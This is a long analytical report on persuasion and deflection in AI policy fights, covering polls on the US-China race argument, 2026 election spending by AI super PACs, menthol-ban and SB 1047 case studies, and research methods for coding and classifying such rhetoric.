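The argument that America must beat China in AI does best among Trump's most committed supporters. *Poll* (2026), a May news story, reports that voters who identified with his MAGA movement split evenly, 42% to 42%, between making AI safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China. Among his other voters, 54% chose safety even if China then moved faster. This roughly fits identity-protective cognition, since a president's keenest supporters would feel the most pressure to agree with him. But people who already cared most about beating China may also have been the most likely to join the movement.

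### Polls paid for by one side

Poll wording can mislead even when nobody intends it to, and organisations with a stake in the answer often write the questions. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, wants a single federal policy on AI in place of state laws. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) includes the full questions. Pollsters asked 1,978 registered voters to choose between a single national policy and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", and 71% chose the national policy. They then asked the same people about a dozen more questions, almost all of which presented TechNet's side. One was whether fragmented laws would make it harder to "beat adversaries like China". When the pollsters repeated the original choice, 75% chose the national policy, and TechNet used that number as its headline figure.

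The AI Policy Institute works to convince people that government must oversee AI because superintelligence could be catastrophic, and it has a sister organisation that lobbies. Its survey of 1,007 likely voters, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states regulate until Congress passes a law, and another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Many of the people who chose TechNet's "single national policy" would probably have chosen state regulation until Congress acts if TechNet had offered it, so both groups could truthfully report that voters were on their side.

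The institute also reported that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. Its "no regulation" option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on AI users, a position few politicians take. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across the institute's eight ways of asking about it. To its credit, the institute published that range and its wording, but a campaigner who quotes only the top figure reports support 19 points higher than the lowest result.

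An earlier poll for the institute, reported by TIME in 2024, tested the race argument directly. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over being the first country to have extremely powerful AI. But the poll described the careful approach as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone worried about China could have chosen it for that reason.

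Advocates of regulation also use national pride openly. In ARI's *AI Models Republican Voter Survey topline* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI rules, asked Republicans to imagine Trump sitting across the table from China and making it accept "American rules on artificial intelligence". The same question mentioned terrorists and nuclear weapons, and 77% supported the idea. The result is useful to campaigners who want to sell a treaty to Republicans, but it is weak evidence of what Republicans would think of a treaty that also bound American companies. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear for their jobs, commissioned another poll on guardrails and the lead over China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that respondents favoured guardrails.

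America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, asked people how fast AI should be developed, before and after telling them about the threat of a Chinese lead. Afterwards 33% wanted policies for developing AI as fast as possible. The group calls this a 14% increase, presumably meaning 14 percentage points. That is one of the largest shifts reported for the race argument, though two-thirds still did not choose speed. Neither this poll nor TechNet's had a comparison group that answered twice without hearing the messages, and some people change their answers simply because they are asked again.

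### Fairer tests

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland briefs people and shows them arguments from both sides before asking for a decision. In its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults considered whether the government should require tests of AI systems that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. Sixty per cent found it convincing that too much caution would hurt innovation. More people, 69%, found it convincing that "Federal bureaucrats" would insert their own bias into the tests, and the share was higher among Republicans. But the arguments in favour convinced between 77% and 84%, and at the end 79% supported testing, including 84% of Republicans. People can evidently accept a trade-off argument and still think the rule is worthwhile. The programme's director, Steven Kull, concluded that the public is wary of regulation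 but "more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI" (University of Maryland, 2025).

In a conjoint experiment, researchers show each person pairs of invented policies with several features that vary at random and ask which policy they would choose, rather than asking directly which value they prefer. Over thousands of choices, the researchers can calculate how much each feature adds to a policy's chances of being chosen. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report one they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each policy aimed either to protect people from AI's harms or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

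People chose policies aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than policies aimed at innovation, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other features. In about 43% of pairs, both policies had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. When the aims differed, the safety policy must have won about 60% of the time. That is a clear preference, but much weaker than the eight in ten in the Fox News poll. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, while in China it was too small to rule out chance. Left-right ideology made no difference. Lundgren and Tallberg did not mention a rival country, so their result bears on the race argument only indirectly.

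For *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a randomised experiment in 2018, before most people had used a chatbot. They gave some Americans a short news article saying that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, which did little to change their views. The only article with a clear effect warned, with a quotation from Elon Musk, that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. It lowered support for military investment in AI. Many people saw no conflict between investing more and cooperating with China, so an argument that assumes they must choose may not persuade them.

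### Competing stories about jobs

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested political messages about AI and jobs. They registered their hypotheses in advance and surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. A randomly chosen group read nothing, and the others each read one of three statements by a fictitious politician. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and support for AI, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. Those who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

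The pessimistic story raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from about 64%. The optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points, and its effect came entirely from people who had started out pessimistic. The theory of identity-protective cognition predicts the opposite, that people will hold their views more firmly when a politician contradicts them. Battiston and colleagues also found no significant difference in the effects by political ideology. Their explanation is that people know little about AI and are unsure how it will affect them, so they have no fixed side to defend.

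The participants could also say which of three Change.org petitions they would sign. The optimistic and balanced stories each made people about three points less willing to sign any of them, and the pessimistic story made no significant difference. Only about 3% of the sample actually signed one. A couple of months later the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again and found no remaining differences in their policy views. A lot had happened in between, including Trump's election, and a campaign can expose people to far more than one reading of a short text. Still, a company that wants a lasting change of opinion would probably have to keep paying to spread its message.

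No politician in the experiment accused a critic of despising workers, but a comparison of real quotations comes closer to testing such language. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed American voters statements by well-known people without naming the speakers. They work for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes a federal ban on state AI laws. David Sacks's statement that the country must do everything it can "to help our companies win" got 35% agreement and 21% disagreement. Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI is "against the working man" got 44% agreement. Pope Leo XIV's call for AI's builders to cultivate moral discernment got the most agreement, at 60%. Hawley's identity claim, made by a critic, was more popular than a defender's appeal to national victory, but the statements differ in too many ways to tell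 whether the identity claim is the reason.

Voters' response to this framing depends partly on how critics answer it. Cousens, Smith and Russell (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, gave voters the argument that the country should build more data centres to create jobs and "stay competitive with countries like China", followed by two rebuttals. A call to build them in a way that protects consumers and makes technology companies pay their share came out 44 points ahead. A call to slow or stop construction, which also attacked "tech billionaires", came out only 4 points ahead. The first rebuttal accepts the goal and argues about the terms, so defenders have little basis for accusing critics of disloyalty.

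### What happens when people learn who paid

Experiments on front groups mostly come from outside AI. Michael Pfau and colleagues reported in 2007 that campaigns by groups with innocent-sounding names moved opinion towards the companies behind them. When participants learned who the sponsor was, the campaigns damaged its reputation. Warning participants beforehand reduced the campaigns' effect. In 2011 Charles Cho and colleagues had people browse invented websites about global warming. Those who read sites modelled on industry front groups were less certain about the causes of global warming than those who read sites modelled on real grassroots groups.

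Political ads show a similar pattern. Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found in 2015 that an attack ad worked better when an unfamiliar group sponsored it than when a candidate did, and that telling viewers about the group's donors reduced this advantage. That gives a super PAC a reason to choose a name like Think Big. But the researchers showed people the donor information directly. Disclosure in a public database probably has a much weaker effect on voters, though journalists and opposing candidates can use it.

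### The votes of 2026

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, became the first target of Leading the Future in November 2025. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had failed. Bores was far from leading a crowded field for the Democratic nomination, and opposition from a $100 million network brought him attention. Josh Vlasto, the network's spokesman, told Weigel that the effective altruism movement was using Bores, and asked whether people would rather have the United States or China controlling AI. Bores replied that his opponents were "searching for a boogeyman".

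Seven months later Bores lost. His defeat is weak evidence that either accusation worked, because the ads against him concentrated on his former job at Palantir, his allies also spent heavily, and voters had several other candidates. His defeat also didn't stop the RAISE Act, because Governor Kathy Hochul had already signed a weakened version in December 2025.

Gage reports that in November the industry won only one of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres, in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures were spread over ten states, with almost 20 in Ohio. Trump and others had spent months saying that refusing data centres would leave towns poor or help China, but they evidently did not convince these voters. The voters were not typical, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where many residents already object.

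An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined two issues, and a voter worried about electricity bills could give the same answer as one who wanted more data centres.

The super PACs' records are harder to interpret than they look. By Gage's account, Leading the Future lost three competitive races, one for the Senate in South Carolina and two for the House in Montana and North Carolina. Four of the Democrats whom Public First's network supported won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, but four of its five listed Republicans lost. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which campaign against the AI industry's political money, opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. Nine were Republicans, including Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups targeted.

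Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, and party explains most of these results better than AI does. The three losing candidates whom Leading the Future backed were all Republicans. In Florida's 25th district, the network supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat a Republican backed by Public First's network.

Even in an ordinary year, the results could not isolate the effect of a frame. Super PACs choose their races, often based on who is likely to win. Their ads mix several messages and frequently leave out AI, and the other side runs ads at the same time. To measure how the race argument affects votes, someone would have to show it in randomly chosen areas and compare the results with those elsewhere. Campaigns sometimes run such tests privately, but the networks have published none.

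In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent at least $3.2 million supporting Darline Graham for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", using the AI industry's support against her much as the industry's defenders use effective altruist money against its critics. Andrews won. The nickname may have contributed, or she may have won because it was a Democratic year.

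### Lawmakers

Most Americans want more rules than Congress has passed. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% said the government has done too little to regulate AI. That October, the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) summed up surveys of more than 40,000 people and listed the risks of AI among the issues on which majorities of both parties agree and Congress has not acted. Lawmakers hear from lobbyists every week and from most voters only at elections. They may also see the issue differently from most voters. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, highly educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than everyone else.

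Samm Sacks, a New America researcher, told Transformer that it was "an open secret" in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The attempt to ban state AI laws is a good test of that claim. The House passed a ten-year ban in May 2025, but it was a short passage in an enormous budget bill that also covered taxes and health care, so the vote does not show that the China argument persuaded a majority. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she had not known the ban was there and would have voted against the bill because of it.

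In the Senate, Ted Cruz, who had made the China argument most prominently, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried about its effect on state laws protecting children and musicians. She negotiated a compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it. In the end, Cruz himself voted to remove the ban. The China argument competed with concerns about children and states' rights, which many Republicans care about at least as much.

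Supporters tried again that autumn to pass a ban on state AI laws by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump urged them on, writing that China would easily catch up unless the country had one federal standard. That attempt failed too. In the same negotiations, lawmakers dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Its supporters had also argued that the country was in a race with China, and Nvidia had lobbied against it.

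The race argument had more success with the president, who could act without a majority vote. In December 2025 Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws, describing a race with adversaries "for supremacy". He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The order could not repeal state laws, but legislators considering new ones now had to weigh the risk of a lawsuit and of losing money for rural internet connections.

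## How to tell deflection from a real grievance

A legislator who hears that a bill would hurt start-ups, miners or Black smokers can make two mistakes. She can drop a good rule because a company has used the group to protect itself, or she can ignore people the rule would really hurt because companies have used that excuse before.

Defenders of a technology can also dismiss a real grievance by questioning the outlook of the people who have it. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach retells a case from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In the 1950s, researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvested tomatoes cheaply for farms large enough to afford it. An estimated 32,000 jobs in the tomato industry disappeared. An organisation representing farm workers sued university officials for spending public money on a technology that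 benefited "a handful of private interests". Many people regarded the machine's opponents as "antitechnology" or "antiprogress", and the workers' losses were never fairly considered.

### Five questions

These questions can help in a single case:

1. Does the reply address the harm?
2. Does the speaker state the cost to the group in a way that someone can check?
3. Does the speaker support changes that would spare the group and keep the rule?
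4. Do members of the group who take no industry money say the same?
5. Would the speaker accept the argument from an opponent?

A speaker who answers the safety criticism is not deflecting, even if the answer is wrong. The remaining questions help establish whether the group has a real complaint and whether the speaker cares about it. A company can use a real complaint to deflect.

A claim of harm can be checked if it includes who would lose, how, and roughly how much. It is fair to expect this detail from a company that employs economists, but less fair to expect it from a tenants' group.

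The speaker's attitude to a narrower rule is probably the most informative of the five, because it is hard to fake for long. Someone worried only about the group should welcome an exemption for it, so a speaker who rejects every version of the rule probably objects to the rule itself. But people with a real grievance may also reject every version. No exemption could save a mine that a climate law is meant to close, and people often misled by officials may not trust a promised safeguard.

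Checking whether group members who take no industry money make the same complaint shows whether it exists independently of the company. It can't show that the whole group agrees, since groups seldom do. Asking whether the speaker would accept the same argument from an opponent can expose inconsistency in critics as easily as in companies. The answers to the five questions don't add up to a score.

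### Would a menthol ban bring more policing?

Black Americans have reason to fear what police might do with a cigarette law. In July 2014, New York police stopped Eric Garner and accused him of selling untaxed cigarettes, and he died after an officer put him in a chokehold. George Floyd's fatal arrest in 2020 came after he bought cigarettes with a suspected counterfeit $20 bill. Corporate Accountability, which campaigns against tobacco companies, also recounts Floyd's arrest.

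Reynolds American, which had the most to lose from a menthol ban, used this fear. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid protesters, free lunches and backroom chats* (2022) describes a $40,000 lunch that the company bought for the National Black Caucus of State Legislators in December 2021. Wayne Harris, a retired deputy police chief, showed the guests a picture of an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck and argued that banning menthol would push sales underground and increase the policing of Black communities. Harris chairs the board of the Law Enforcement Action Partnership (Leap), which opposes the war on drugs. He did not mention that Reynolds had provided more than a third of Leap's 2019 funds.

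Leap did address the harm. It told the Bureau that smoking was "a terrible idea" but doubted that criminalising cigarettes would make people quit. Some evidence supports that doubt. *An evaluation of Massachusetts’ flavored tobacco restriction one year after policy implementation* found no significant change in smoking, relative to Connecticut, among adults overall or among African Americans. But a year is a short time, and smokers could shop in a neighbouring state. In pooled research that Frank and colleagues cite, about half of menthol smokers switched to another product or crossed a border to buy menthols after a ban. The protesters who stood outside Los Angeles City Hall in June 2021 with signs such as "Whites can smoke. Blacks cannot." did not address the harm. They also misdescribed the California law, which banned flavoured tobacco for everyone.

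The predicted harm depends on three steps, and researchers can check each one. A menthol ban has to create an illegal market, police have to pursue it, and that enforcement has to fall on Black people. *The actual and anticipated effects of a menthol cigarette ban*, a review of research, includes a study of Nova Scotia, which banned menthol in 2015. The study found no increase in seizures of illicit cigarettes, menthol or otherwise, in tax records from 2012 to 2018. That is evidence against the first step, but seizures also depend on how hard officers look, and an American city may differ from a Canadian province. The most direct evidence on the other two steps would be the number of police stops over cigarettes in Massachusetts and California before and after their bans.

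Enforcing a menthol ban against companies instead of smokers would reduce the danger from policing. Villanti and colleagues want enforcement to focus on manufacturers and retailers, and Frank and colleagues add that nobody should face criminal charges for using or possessing menthols. California's law already worked much like this, since it fined shops and did not punish smokers. R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris USA still gave more than $20 million to the campaign to block it. If policing had been their main concern, they would have had little reason to fight that law.

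However, a law that spares smokers would not protect a man in Garner's position, because police accused him of *selling* cigarettes. To answer the fear fully, a legislature would also have to limit what police may do about small street sales.

Many people who take no tobacco money share the fear. Frank and colleagues report that Black opponents of a menthol ban worry about racial profiling. Carol McGruder, a co-founder of the African American Tobacco Control Leadership Council and a leading supporter of such bans, accepts that the grievances are legitimate and accuses tobacco executives of exploiting them. Leap answered questions about its funding by saying that its "message has been the same for two decades". If so, Reynolds paid to amplify a view that Leap already held.

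Some of the other objections are harder to credit. Neighborhood Forward, which organised the Los Angeles rally, offered people $80 to attend for about three hours. One of its directors had lobbied for Reynolds in 2019. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Pastor offered $250,000 to oppose menthol cigarette ban* (2022), the Detroit civil rights campaigner Horace Sheffield was offered money to lead a campaign against a ban and heard that the money came from R.J. Reynolds. By 2022 the NAACP and members of the Congressional Black Caucus supported a national ban on sales, although the tobacco industry had given money to both organisations.

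To test for consistency, suppose a campaigner said that police should stop pursuing untaxed cigarettes because that kind of policing led to Garner's death. Leap would presumably agree, but Reynolds might not, since untaxed cigarettes undercut its own. Tobacco companies also made the argument long before they applied it to Black smokers. Ulucanlar and colleagues found warnings about illicit trade in 14 of their 65 papers, and the claim that a policy would "criminalise the public" in four, all in research on taxes and marketing rules. The argument can still be right about a particular rule even if companies use it against many rules.

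The grievance is real and Leap seems to hold it sincerely, but Reynolds used it mainly to protect its sales. A legislator could reasonably have voted for the ban and insisted on limits to enforcement.

### A letter about California's AI bill

Eight Democrats in Congress sent Governor Newsom a letter opposing SB 1047, in which they spoke for California's economy and the people who work on AI there. Many safety advocates regarded their case as an industry talking point, which makes the letter a good test.

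The representatives did address the harm in their letter, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons. Casper and colleagues think this sets the standard too high, because some rules are needed to produce the evidence. They note that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. But the disagreement is about the danger and how to respond to it, so the letter is not an identity-based deflection.

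The representatives were much vaguer about the economic harm they expected. They feared "unintended consequences" for American competitiveness but did not say which companies would leave or what work would stop. They also discounted the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent as hypothetical, though the damage to California's economy was a prediction too. If a supporter had asked Newsom to sign the bill because failing to regulate might have unintended consequences, the representatives would probably have asked for evidence.

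The final version of SB 1047 already left out nearly all start-ups, but the signatories' request for a veto does not show that they opposed every version. A better check would be whether they supported its narrower successor, SB 53.

People in AI who take no industry money are unusually hard to find. Even among the non-profits that had concerns about SB 1047, Mozilla gets most of its income from Google, and EleutherAI has relied on companies for donations and computing power. Many academics have also taken company money. Their worries may still be sincere, but comparing them with unfunded members is much less useful here than it was for menthol.

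David Sacks's complaint that state rules were damaging start-ups does worse on the same questions. He dismissed the safety concern as fear-mongering without saying why it was wrong, and did not explain why SB 53's lighter duties for smaller companies were inadequate. Concern for start-ups can therefore be part of an answer that deserves a reply or part of a deflection.

### Is the opponent an industry shill?

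A shill pretends to be independent while promoting the interests of whoever pays them. Critics of AI companies often make or imply this accusation, and they should face the same questions.

In 2024 seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that policies that commit a government heavily should rest on strong evidence of risk. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen had for-profit affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and the other four had co-founded AI companies. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the views were personal, but it did not name the companies.

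This accusation holds up fairly well. Anyone can check it, because Casper and colleagues name the researchers and the companies. They also answer the article's argument, objecting that its proposed milestones are too vague to tell when governments have met them. For example, one milestone is a classification of AI risks, and they point to an existing database that arguably meets it already. They complain about the missing disclosure but do not ask anyone to ignore the article, which is equivalent to seeking a remedy that spares the group.

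The evidence does not show that the five were shills, since people evidently come to their view without a company to protect. Twelve of their co-authors reached the same conclusion and, by Casper and colleagues' count, had no such undisclosed tie. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor at Princeton also argue that governments should not act on speculative estimates of AI risk, and Casper and colleagues quote them without alleging any conflict of interest.

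Someone who complains about undisclosed conflicts of interest should accept the same complaint about their own side. Casper and colleagues say that a policymaker might read the article differently if the conflicts of interest were clear. The same is true of a paper that calls for strict rules and was written by people who depend on grants from funders who want strict rules. A critic who demands disclosure from a start-up founder but resents the same question about a safety grant is applying the standard inconsistently.

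### How researchers build a coding scheme

Asking five questions about each reply is slow for a collection as large as the 175,000 comments the FDA received on its menthol rule. To study material on that scale, researchers write a coding scheme, a list of categories with definitions and rules for borderline cases. Several people then independently label the same sample of texts. Where they disagree, the researchers rewrite the definitions, merge categories or drop them, and test the revised scheme on new texts.

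Faye Holder and colleagues developed categories for the messages in Facebook advertisements by oil and gas companies and their allies. *Predicting Narratives of Climate Obstruction in Social Media Advertising* (Rowlands, Morio and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Holder's team began with four themes and 25 subcategories, and cut the subcategories to 12 after three rounds of testing. One theme was the "patriotic energy mix", the message that producing oil and gas at home benefits the country. Five experts needed an estimated 120 hours to label about 1,500 ads.

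A simple percentage of agreement between coders can mislead. If deflection is rare, two people who label almost everything "not deflection" will agree most of the time without having understood the definition. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement to expect from chance. Suppose two coders, Ana and Ben, each label the same 100 replies, with these invented results:

| | Ben: deflection | Ben: not deflection | Total |
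|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: deflection | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Ana: not deflection | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 75 = 85 replies, so the observed agreement is 0.85. Ana says "deflection" 15% of the time and Ben 20%. If they labelled at random at those rates, both would say "deflection" in 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 of cases and both would say "not deflection" in 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The agreement expected from chance is therefore 0.71. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

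κ = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.14 / 0.29 ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Ana and Ben's kappa of 0.48 is "moderate" by a common rule of thumb, although the boundaries are arbitrary. They agree on 85% of the replies, but on only 10 of the 25 that at least one of them called deflection, so their definition needs work. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two coders.

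Holder's team reached a Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement between coders, of 0.78 for its four themes. *A Multimodal Benchmark for Framing of Oil & Gas Advertising* (Morio, Rowlands and colleagues, 2025) tried the same scheme on energy companies' YouTube videos, but its coders could not agree well enough. The videos rarely mentioned jobs or energy independence outright and relied on images of wind turbines or smiling workers. The team switched to labels for the *impression* a video gives, such as "Patriotism" or "Community and Life", and reached 0.61, or 0.46 by another method of calculation. An explicit claim, such as that critics hate coal miners, is easier to code than an image, such as a miner hugging his children.

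Coders who work with a language model need another precaution, because they may adopt its answer. *When Models Disagree* (2026) describes a procedure for sorting public comments in which people first labelled 40 comments on their own and copied out a quotation as evidence for each label. Then they saw the labels four models had given the same comments and decided whether to keep their own. Because the researchers had both sets of answers, they could see when someone had changed a label after seeing the models' labels.

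### What classifiers can detect

Once people have labelled enough texts, a computer model can learn to label the rest. The best-developed examples concern climate change. In *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (2021), Coan, Boussalis and colleagues trained a model on paragraphs from conservative think tanks and contrarian blogs. Their scheme has five main claims, roughly that warming isn't happening, humans aren't causing it, it isn't bad, solutions won't work, and climate scientists and campaigners are unreliable. Under the last of these, *Augmented CARDS* (2024), a later version for Twitter, lists the category closest to a loyalty accusation, the claim that the climate movement is "alarmist" or "corrupt".

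In *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026) applied a revised scheme to speeches in the US Congress from 1994 onwards. Trained student coders labelled 2,151 paragraphs, with at least three coders for each. They agreed 79.8% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.501, and the gap between the two figures is much like the one for Ana and Ben. An expert then settled the labels for the 510 paragraphs the coders had disagreed on.

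The best model that Coan and colleagues trained had a precision of 0.866 and a recall of 0.848 on those paragraphs. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are right, and recall is the share of real cases it finds. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.852. This is impressive for a task that trained students found difficult, but Coan and colleagues have checked the model only on speeches in Congress.

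The model also can't show whether a claim is true, which a legislator would need to know. One of its categories is the claim that climate policy harms vulnerable members of society. The model would give that claim the same label whether it came from a coal company's lobbyist or a pensioner who can't pay her heating bill. Coan and colleagues say that their model cannot detect misinformation on its own, and that its counts are at best an upper limit on misleading claims. *Detecting Fallacies in Climate Misinformation* (2024) tries to go further by identifying faulty reasoning, and reports that earlier attempts to do so had low accuracy. Even a model that detected every fallacy could not show whether a claimed harm was real.

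Models were worse at detecting frames in oil and gas advertising, especially patriotic ones. In Rowlands and colleagues' study of Facebook ads, the best model working from the text had an F1 score of 71.4 out of 100 overall but only 57.8 on the patriotic frame. The text of one ad that the models got wrong only wished people a happy Independence Day, and the frames were in the attached video. Morio and colleagues tested models on 706 videos. On the YouTube videos, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 71.0 overall and 84.9 on "Community and Life", but 52.1 on "Patriotism". It also tended to label videos patriotic when the experts did not. Newer models would probably do better, but the experts agreed only moderately on the labels used for scoring, so a very high score might partly mean that a model had learned one team's labeling habits.

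Researchers can also study language without labelling frames. Fitzpatrick and Sun (2026), in *Investigation of Differences in Tobacco Use Language Between Groups*, collected ten million words that British American Tobacco, Philip Morris International and four health organisations published between 2003 and 2023. They added two large collections of everyday British and American English and used a program to find the words that appear unusually often within five words of "smoker". Only 7 of the 23 labels for types of smoker, such as "former" and "heavy", were common to all four collections. Health organisations classified smokers with terms such as "nondaily". The companies wrote about "adult" smokers who might "switch" or "convert", but also about "deceased" smokers and their "heirs".

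Those heirs come from lawsuits, which companies describe to investors in the annual and sustainability reports that make up about two-thirds of their words in the collection. The collection leaves out the smokers' rights leaflets and the paid protesters' placards because the companies did not publish them under their own names. Fitzpatrick and Sun have good evidence of how companies write as themselves, but an industry that wanted to "speak as the smoker" would do it in material outside the collection.

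### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier gives poor results when it looks for something rare. Suppose a regulator receives 10,000 responses to a consultation, 500 of them deflections, and uses a classifier that catches 90% of deflections and wrongly flags 10% of the other responses. These two rates are invented, but many developers would be pleased with them. The classifier would flag 450 deflections and 950 other responses, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

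The classifier flags 450 of the 500 deflections and 10% of the 9,500 other responses, which is 950. Only 450 of the regulator's 1,400 flagged responses, about 32%, are deflections. If half of the responses had been deflections, about 90% of the same classifier's flags would have been correct. The difference is due to the base rate, the share of responses that are deflections.

*Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020) reports a real case of this problem. Several classifiers identified political ads with 94% accuracy in a sample with nearly equal numbers of political and non-political ads, but non-political ads are far more common on Facebook itself. The paper therefore also measured how many political ads the classifiers caught when they could wrongly flag only 1% or 3% of non-political ads. In the imaginary consultation, cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% while still catching 450 deflections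 would raise the share of flags that are correct to about 83%.

The 950 false alarms would tend to come from people who feel that their community is under attack, including those with a real grievance, because the classifier flags talk of such attacks. A regulator who threw out the flagged responses would mostly discard honest ones, and perhaps the most heartfelt of them.

The flags still help a team looking for deflections, which can read the 1,400 flagged responses instead of all 10,000 and miss only 50 deflections. The regulator can also use the flags to estimate how many deflections there are. If D is the number of deflections, the classifier will flag 0.9D of them plus 0.1 × (10,000 − D) other responses, or 1,000 + 0.8D in total. Setting that equal to 1,400 gives D = 500, which is correct, whereas the number of flags is nearly three times as high. The estimate depends on having measured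 the error rates on the same kind of text. If the classifier wrongly flagged 12% of honest responses and the regulator assumed 10%, the estimate would rise to about 740.

### What text can show and what needs records

A careful reader can usually tell from the text whether a reply addresses the harm and whether it states a checkable cost. The reader needs the speaker's other statements and votes to tell whether the speaker would accept a narrower rule, or the same argument from an opponent. The text is much less useful for judging who is independent.

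In *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing*, Kubinec and Mahajan (2025) used language models and human coders to look for misleading climate advertising among 11 million social and political ads on Meta's platforms. They had to look beyond the wording to learn who was behind the ads, and found that many came from organisations with undisclosed links to the fossil fuel industry. Meta's targeting data showed that advertisers aimed the ads at left-leaning communities with fossil fuel assets. In the American midterms, investigators at Bellingcat and Model Republic likewise needed campaign filings and tracking links to connect messages with sponsors.

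The wording of public comments may become an even poorer guide to whether a grievance is real as more people write them with AI. *DOCKET* (2026) compares language models' comments on proposed American rules with those that people and organisations submitted. In the human comments, companies wrote mostly about cost, unions about safety, and individuals about many things. Personal experience made up 5.8% of the human claims and 0.8% of the models', while procedure made up 16% of the human claims and 60% of the models'. The models agreed most with government and industry, which also write in that procedural style. If a shopkeeper with a real worry asks a chatbot to polish her comment, it could therefore read like one from a trade association.

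Funding records have gaps too. In Denver, the city council member Kevin Flynn proposed exempting menthol from a ban on flavoured tobacco. He told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that, as a white man, he felt uncomfortable telling his Black constituents what they couldn't buy. The first person to approach him about the bill was Denice Edwards, a Reynolds lobbyist he had known for decades, who opposed a menthol ban. Flynn said he knew of her ties to a tobacco company, but she had not disclosed them on the city's lobbying register. She had asked for the meeting by phone, so there was no public comment for a classifier to analyse either.

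## How researchers and regulators can answer

The lobbyist who first approached Denver City Council member Kevin Flynn about menthol had not disclosed her tobacco ties on the city's lobbying register. The WHO's tobacco treaty has a clause meant to make such approaches rarer and more visible, but the United States never ratified the treaty. Such clauses change who gets to speak to officials. Legislators can also change a rule so that the group it is said to attack has less to fear from it, and critics can publicly answer the claim that they are attacking that group.

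### The tobacco treaty's rule on industry influence

Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under guidelines from 2008, officials should deal with tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and should do so openly. They should also refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements. The guidelines cover both the industry and "those working to further its interests", so a company cannot avoid them by acting through a front group.

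*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) uses British tobacco regulation to show the weakness of voluntary agreements. Under a 1972 agreement, cigarette packets could carry "health hints" such as "leave a long stub". Britain did not require health warnings until 1991, and then they covered 6% of the pack. An industry planning document from 1989 shows that companies knew voluntary agreements didn't work. Companies liked them because they held off binding rules and provided access to ministers.

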